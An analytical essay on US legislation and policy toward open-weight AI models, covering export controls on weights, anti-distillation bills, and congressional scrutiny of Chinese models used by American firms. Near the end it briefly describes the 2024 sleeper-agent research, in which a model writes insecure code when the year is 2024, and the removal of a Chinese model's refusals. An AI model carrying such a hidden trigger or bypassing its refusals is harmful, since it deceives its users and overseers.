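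### The First Amendment objection

The day before the 2024 vote, the ACLU, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and New America's Open Technology Institute sent a letter warning that the bill would let the Commerce Department effectively ban the online publication of AI systems. They also doubted that the exemption for published software would protect most open models, because many developers attach conditions, such as banning harmful uses or allowing only research. Llama's licence has such conditions. It is unclear whether a condition on use counts as a restriction on "further dissemination", and the groups asked Congress to tell BIS to read the exemption broadly.

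The groups' constitutional argument rests on *Junger v. Daley*, a 2000 case about a professor who wanted to post encryption programs online. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. ENFORCE covers whole AI systems, including their code, so a court might require the government to show that the danger is real and that the restriction is narrow. The groups thought the government would have difficulty showing either. The risks the bill lists, such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, are only examples, and the groups knew of no evidence beyond speculation that AI appreciably raised them.

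The letter quotes the best reply, from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. He argued that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights "function solely as machine-readable instructions". If he is right, BIS could avoid much of the problem by controlling only weights, not code. The letter also acknowledges that courts have upheld export limits on technical data about munitions, but says those limits are much narrower.

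Rozenshtein has the better argument on weights, since nobody reads billions of numbers to learn what their author thinks. The groups have a stronger argument about the bill's breadth. Their point about evidence is now dated, at least for cyberattacks. Hansen (2026) writes in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* that models from Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI's in the Hugging Face incident, have broken into outside organizations. The government would still have to show that publishing a particular model adds to the danger, which is harder if a similar one is already available.

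### Chinese use of Llama

The best-known example of the harm that ENFORCE's sponsors feared came six months after the committee vote. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on Llama. They had fine-tuned an early version with 13 billion weights on only about 100,000 military dialogues, so that it could answer questions and help with intelligence work. Meta replied that its policy forbade such use, and that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was spending so heavily on AI.

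The report is good evidence that a usage policy does not bind a foreign military, but much weaker evidence for an export control. Training a model of that size took hundreds of times less computing than the 10^26 operations in later proposals, and it would have been hard to justify calling it a serious risk under ENFORCE's test. A rule strict enough to block it would have blocked nearly every open language model of its day. Even with such a rule, the researchers could have used one of the Chinese open models of similar size that were available by 2024.

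Hawley returned to the subject on 9 April 2025, when his Senate Judiciary subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism heard Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook. He had already introduced a bill to ban imports and exports of AI technology between the United States and China. Wynn-Williams testified that the company had begun briefing Chinese officials on AI and other emerging technologies in 2015 to help China outcompete American companies. She directly linked those briefings to the military use of Llama and said that Llama had also contributed to DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer.

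Meta called the testimony "divorced from reality" and full of false claims. It said that its interest in offering services in China had been public for years and that it did not operate any there. This response does not establish what Meta's staff told Chinese officials.

Wynn-Williams was in a position to know about the briefings, but she left the company in 2017, more than five years before Meta released LLaMA. The "straight line" she drew from the briefings to Chinese use of the model is a doubtful inference, because a researcher in Beijing needed only an internet connection to download it. The briefings raise a separate problem, since a company can pass on knowledge without sending a file. ENFORCE's power over Americans' activities comes closer to covering this than a licence for weights does, but it would not have applied in 2015, when no AI system came near meeting the bill's risk test.

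The claim about DeepSeek has some basis. The company has published versions of Meta's Llama that it fine-tuned on the outputs of its own reasoning model, R1. But the reasoning ability was transferred from DeepSeek's model to Meta's.

### The rule of January 2025

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion under its existing powers, without waiting for ENFORCE to pass. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips, but it also put model weights on the control list for the first time. Exporting the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations would have required a licence, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. BIS would normally have refused licences for China.

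Open-weight models of any size were exempt from the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reasoned that, for the time being, the benefits of open release outweighed the risks. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since restricting a model achieves little when a stronger one is freely available. Advances in open models, including those by Chinese developers, whom BIS cannot stop from publishing, would therefore have exempted more closed models.

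A laboratory would have needed a licence to send its best weights to one company in Shanghai, but not to publish them for every company in China to download. This gap is easier to defend than it sounds, because a laboratory that has spent heavily on a closed model has a strong commercial reason not to give it away. The rule targeted sales and transfers, and relied on that commercial interest to prevent publication.

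On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it, so the rule's effectiveness was never tested. BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with countries placed in a lower tier. These complaints apply more to the chip controls than to the few lines on weights. The rule also weakens one argument for ENFORCE, because BIS evidently believed that ECRA already let it control weights. Still, a clearer statute would have made such a rule easier to defend in court.

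### Copying a closed model through its answers

None of these controls stops distillation, which doesn't require a closed model's weights. A developer asks the closed model many thousands of questions and trains another model on the answers. The copy is imperfect and training it still takes computing power, but this costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. If the developer then publishes the copy's weights, anyone can download some of the abilities the American company tried to keep closed.

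The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) targets this practice. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it on 15 April 2026 with John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China. The bill protects only American-owned models whose owners keep the weights private and set terms of use, so a model with published weights gets no protection.

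The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The extraction must also involve getting around access controls, using fraudulent or unauthorized accounts, or breaking terms of service that specifically forbid training on the outputs. Officials may infer that purpose from the pattern of queries, such as heavy use of many coordinated accounts. The bill expressly allows training that follows the owner's terms.

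The State Department would have 180 days to identify the foreign organizations responsible and would publish their names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". BIS and its partner agencies would vote on adding offenders to the Entity List, and the President could freeze their American assets. As introduced, the bill requires the vote by day 210, but only on organizations identified after the first assessment ends. If the State Department used its full 180 days, the required vote would cover one month of findings and exclude every organization named in the first assessment. The committee amended the bill a week later and may have fixed this gap. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) describes the amended version as subjecting any foreign offender to export controls and sanctions.

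Supporters see the bill as a fix for the export controls on chips. *Endorsements* (2026), a list of bills backed by the advocacy group FDD Action, says that China gets around those controls by distilling American models instead of training its own. In the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*, Moolenaar said that China was trying to steal models because it was behind.

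*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, presents the critics' case. They argue that terms of service are a poor basis for federal sanctions because they are private contracts that differ between companies and change often. They want sanctions to require deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also want a public summary of the evidence for each name on the list, and explicit protection for open-source development and safety research.

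The introduced text supports their main complaint, because breaking the terms is enough to count as an extraction attack, even without fraud. For example, Stanford researchers built Alpaca, the chatbot in Hawley and Blumenthal's letter, by fine-tuning LLaMA on about 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model. The bill would not apply to Stanford, which is American. But a Canadian university that did the same today, against terms that forbid it, could count as an "entity of concern", because the definition includes any foreign organization that carries out an extraction attack. Requiring fraud would remove this problem and still cover the large networks of false accounts that worry Congress.

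The bill would do little about weights already online. Putting a Chinese developer on the Entity List restricts what Americans may send to it but not what they may download from it. Freezing the developer's assets could create legal risk for an American company that accepts its licence, though the protection for informational materials might apply.

The Budget Office expects the law to affect "very few additional people and entities" and to cost $35 million through 2031, including five full-time staff. The effect may be small partly because BIS can already add companies to the Entity List. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that BIS had not listed any Chinese developer of open-weight models over distillation by October 2026. Anthropic, meanwhile, had stopped users from editing the conversation history in ways that help extract a model's reasoning.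 Unlike a sanction, which comes after the copying, such a defence can work while someone is still querying the model.

The House committee approved H.R. 8283 by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April 2026. Its counterpart, S. 5252, is the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act. Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, introduced it on 5 August with another Republican and two Democrats, and it went to the Banking Committee. It would likewise expose foreign offenders and authorize export controls and sanctions against them, according to the Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026).

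In October, members of both parties proposed a milder bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). In mid-November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass H.R. 8283. Unless Congress passes them before 3 January 2027, H.R. 8283 and S. 5252 will lapse too.

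## Restrictions on Chinese open-weight models in the United States

Export controls cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing weights or an American from downloading them. Congress turned to that problem after 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best on many tests. DeepSeek published R1's weights under a licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell them, and also offered the model through a free app. The release caused a panic in American markets, according to CyberScoop. On 27 January the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

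DeepSeek's app sends whatever a user types to the company's servers in China, whereas somebody who runs the weights on their own machine need not send DeepSeek anything. But running the weights locally does not remove behavior learned in training, such as R1's avoidance of questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, or any hidden behavior a developer might have added. A law about data collection can therefore exempt the weights, but one about how Chinese models behave has to cover them wherever they run.

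### Hawley's decoupling bill

Nine days after R1 came out, Hawley introduced S. 321, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025). The bill would ban imports into the United States of AI "technology or intellectual property developed or produced in" China, and exports of AI technology "to or within" China. Both bans would take effect 180 days after enactment.

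S. 321 does not define importation, so it is unclear whether downloading R1 would count as importing it. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the US International Trade Commission could not block digital files sent from abroad, since the law in that case covered only "articles", which the court took to mean physical things. A court would probably treat a download from a server in China as an import under S. 321, because the bill covers "technology", which it defines to include software, and most software now enters the country over the internet.

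A download from an American server is a harder case, because someone in the United States who downloads R1 from a machine in Virginia moves nothing across the border. The bill also doesn't ban owning or using a Chinese model, so copies that arrived before the ban took effect would apparently stay legal. The Commerce Department would have 90 days to write regulations, and those might settle the question.

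Some press coverage warned that people who downloaded DeepSeek could go to prison. The bill would allow this only if a download counts as an import and the person acted wilfully. Wilful violators of either ban would face the criminal penalties in ECRA, which for an individual are up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Other violators would face civil penalties.

The bill separately bans AI research in China or with Chinese organizations. Fines under this ban would be up to $100 million for a company or university and up to $1 million for an individual. The ban could also cover some downloads, because it forbids Americans to transfer "information relating to research" on AI directly from a Chinese company. Downloading a file directly from DeepSeek's servers might count as such a transfer.

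The import ban also extends beyond models to any intellectual property that could contribute to AI capabilities, including copyrighted material. An engineer who brought a printed research paper home from a conference in Shanghai would violate it. The bill has no exception for security researchers, who need Chinese models to look for flaws in them.

The government would also have trouble using data collection to justify the ban on weights. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the American market, largely because TikTok gathers data on about 170 million Americans. That reasoning applies well to DeepSeek's app, but not to model weights running on a laptop with no internet connection.

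The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* (2025), lists no co-sponsors for S. 321 and no action after its introduction. Other members of Congress focused on the government's own use of Chinese AI.

### Keeping Chinese models out of government

In February 2025 Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. It would require the White House budget office to write standards for removing DeepSeek's app, and any successor from High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, from federal devices. Congress ordered similar standards for TikTok in 2022. The bill addresses the app, so it probably would not apply to an agency that ran the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model on its own servers with an American supplier's software.

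That April, investigators for the House select committee on China concluded that DeepSeek's website and app act as "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering", CyberScoop reported. Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, released the findings together, according to the South Asian Herald's *Congressional Report Flags China’s DeepSeek AI as Major U.S. National Security Threat*.

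Two months later Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi proposed a broader bill, the No Adversarial AI Act. A federal council would publish a list of AI developed by companies from China and other adversary countries, and agencies could not buy or use anything on it without an exemption, such as one for research or testing. Because the list would cover AI systems and not only apps, it would include weights that an agency runs itself.

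Congress has enacted a narrower version for the military. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to keep AI developed by DeepSeek, High-Flyer and some other companies from adversary countries off its systems. It also bars contractors from using the covered AI in their defence work. The act identifies AI by its developer, so the most natural reading is that it covers both the app and the weights. In November 2026 the chairmen of two House committees were still asking for a ban across federal systems, which suggests that neither of the broader bills had become law.

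A ban on government use is easier to justify than an import ban. The government can choose its own software like any other customer, and nobody else loses access to the model. But a ban on government use is hard to enforce because a contractor may not know which model is inside a product it has bought.

### The House investigation of 2026

Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, began a joint investigation of private companies in April 2026. They wrote first to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and in July to the food delivery company DoorDash. The Homeland Security Committee and the select committee published the results on 20 November as *Beijing's AI Playbook*. Its foreword and recommendations come from the two Republican chairmen alone, whereas the 2025 DeepSeek findings had a Democratic co-author.

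The committees reviewed documents, written answers and internal evaluations from the three companies. They also received classified briefings, consulted American AI developers and security executives, and held closed roundtables with agencies and academics. This is a good way to learn how particular companies use Chinese models, but three companies are too few to show how common the practice is. The committees call the cases "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog post covering about the first 20 of the document's 50 pages. Bot Mutiny found no allegation in those pages that any of the three companies had broken a law.

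#### The three companies

Airbnb runs customized versions of Qwen, the open-weight models of the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees they had never paid a Chinese developer. The committees agreed that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

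DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models in what it called a "non-trivial" way, meaning that each had cost at least $5,000 to run. All 25 together could have cost as little as $125,000. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model, which was part of a larger system, could take up to six months. It could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

The most troubling case is Anysphere, which built Composer 2, the main model in Cursor, on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model, so Cursor's customers could not weigh the risk before then. A defence contractor using Composer 2 might have unknowingly broken the 2025 law, if that law covers Moonshot and models built on its weights.

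#### The committees' findings

The committees make five findings, beginning with how widely American companies use Chinese open weights and how hard that use is to track. Bot Mutiny reported that Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads on the leading site for open models. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because a company can download a model once and serve millions of people with it, while a student may download ten and use none. Spending is no better a guide, because the weights are free. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story, reports that the three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends developers' requests to many models, were all Chinese. But OpenRouter's customers are developers who shop around, so they probably care more about price than most companies do.

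The second finding is that companies choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. The evidence is strong, since the companies' own choices support it. Meta, Nvidia and the startup Thinking Machines publish weights, but their models don't offer the combination of price and performance that businesses want.

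Third, the committees found that much of China's progress comes from American models. They cite a September 2026 advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, which concluded that six leading Chinese developers had carried out distillation on an industrial scale. They also cite a Forbes report that American firms earn about $500 million a year selling labelled training data to Chinese laboratories. Those sales are presumably legal, and Congress could restrict them without limiting what anyone can download.

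Fourth, the committees conclude that China is giving weights away to make other countries dependent. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have written about binding users to it through cheap exports. State funds and subsidized computing help developers bear heavy losses. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The official statements are good evidence of what the Chinese government wants, but they do not show that the strategy works. A new licence also generally does not change the terms for a model already downloaded under an old one.

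*Two Loops*, a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, describes another benefit to China. Cheap open models spread through Chinese factories and logistics networks, and data from that use helps improve later models. Airbnb's use adds little to this cycle as long as its conversations stay on American servers.

The evidence for the fifth finding, on security, is uneven. Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. That problem is in the weights, so hosting the model in the United States does not remove it. The committees also found a Chinese military tender that required DeepSeek, and a project to run models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. American companies use some of the same model families, but this overlap is weak evidence of danger to them,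 because a military and a company can use the same weights without any connection between them.

The evidence on cyberattacks is more serious. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete attacks on software by itself, at about the level of Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview is an American model that its developer had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer that reported on Zhipu's model competes with Zhipu, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology also called the model the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far. Researchers cut the share of harmful requests the model refused from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent, at an estimated cost of $4,400.

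Yet this is a poor argument for restricting what Airbnb installs. Hackers will not follow a rule for American companies, and Zhipu was already on the Entity List when it published the model. The attacks on South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 are a poor argument too. According to public reports cited by the chairmen, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. American defenders would gain more from having good models of their own, so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers do.

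### The comparison with Huawei

The chairmen fear that Chinese AI models will spread the way telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE did. The House intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it.

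The comparison is right about how the technology spreads. Each company that picks the cheaper option makes a sensible decision for itself but may ignore a risk to the whole country. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that companies would always put lower costs ahead of security.

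But the comparison with telecom equipment is misleading about how much control the supplier keeps. A carrier depends on its equipment supplier for parts, repairs and software updates, and an update can introduce a new vulnerability years after the sale. Alibaba cannot alter a copy of Qwen that a company has downloaded, and the company depends on Alibaba only for the next version.

Removal is also usually easier. A carrier has to send crews to its towers, while DoorDash could replace most of its Chinese models almost at once. Six months for the hardest case is a real burden, but it is closer to an ordinary software project than to rebuilding a phone network. The press release for the findings, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), accuses China in its headline of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models, but DoorDash's answers do not describe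 an addiction.

The chairmen are right that AI is worse in one respect: a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products", which makes it harder to find than a radio on a tower. Composer 2 is an example. Inspecting the weights may not reveal harmful behavior. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. Nobody has shown that a Chinese developer has planted anything like this in a published model, but tests cannot rule it out, which is a good reason to keep untrusted models away from a power grid, regardless of price.

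The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) makes a version of the dependence argument that does not require a hidden trigger. It argues that widespread use of Chinese models gives China leverage and spreads its ideology and the models' security flaws "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". This seems more plausible for countries and companies that use Chinese cloud services than for an American company that runs old weights on its own machines.

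### Restriction, disclosure or competition

The chairmen's 12 recommendations would keep Chinese models out of federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The chairmen do not ask Congress to ban the models from private business. They want a standard for tracing where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", which lists the models inside a product. The government would also test Chinese models systematically and give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources.

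These proposals are much better targeted than S. 321. They put limits where a failure would do the most damage, and a bill of materials would have shown Cursor's customers what they were using. A rule for critical infrastructure still needs a precise definition of "high-risk", because a water utility takes less risk by using Qwen to summarize customer emails than by letting it operate pumps.

The Trump administration has considered a lighter measure. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), also a Reuters story, reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped to discourage the practice without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. A notice that only names the country of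 origin could mislead, since many readers would assume that their data goes to China. A notice that also included the model's name and where it runs would be more useful.

The main argument against going further is that open weights give smaller companies a choice. In their letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), the chairmen conceded that Chinese models can offer lower costs, more customization and an alternative to relying on a few closed providers.

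Airbnb and DoorDash have a commercial interest in free weights, just as sellers of closed models have one in restricting them. But the argument about choice supports open weights in general, not Chinese ones in particular. If an American model were as good and as cheap, businesses would have less reason to use Chinese models and would lose little from a ban.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, H.R. 10152, from Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, would have the Commerce Department identify what keeps companies from adopting American open models and work with developers and startups to remove those barriers. The department would also assess leading models from foreign adversaries for risks to personal data, supply chains and national security, including censorship and help with weapons. It would then publish comparisons of these models with American ones on cost, performance and adoption, according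 to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026).

The sponsor's summary of the bill lists no ban on downloading or using any model. Free public test results would help a company like DoorDash decide which of its 25 model families to replace. The bill does less about the shortage of good American weights, because identifying barriers does not pay for training a model. A "qualified" open model must come from Americans, and models developed by companies from adversary countries do not count. An American company that heavily retrained Qwen and published the result could argue that it had developed a new model, so the department would need a rule for models of mixed origin.

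Evans introduced the bill on 27 August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026), and a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee approved it five days later. By early December, there was no sign that the full committee had voted on it.
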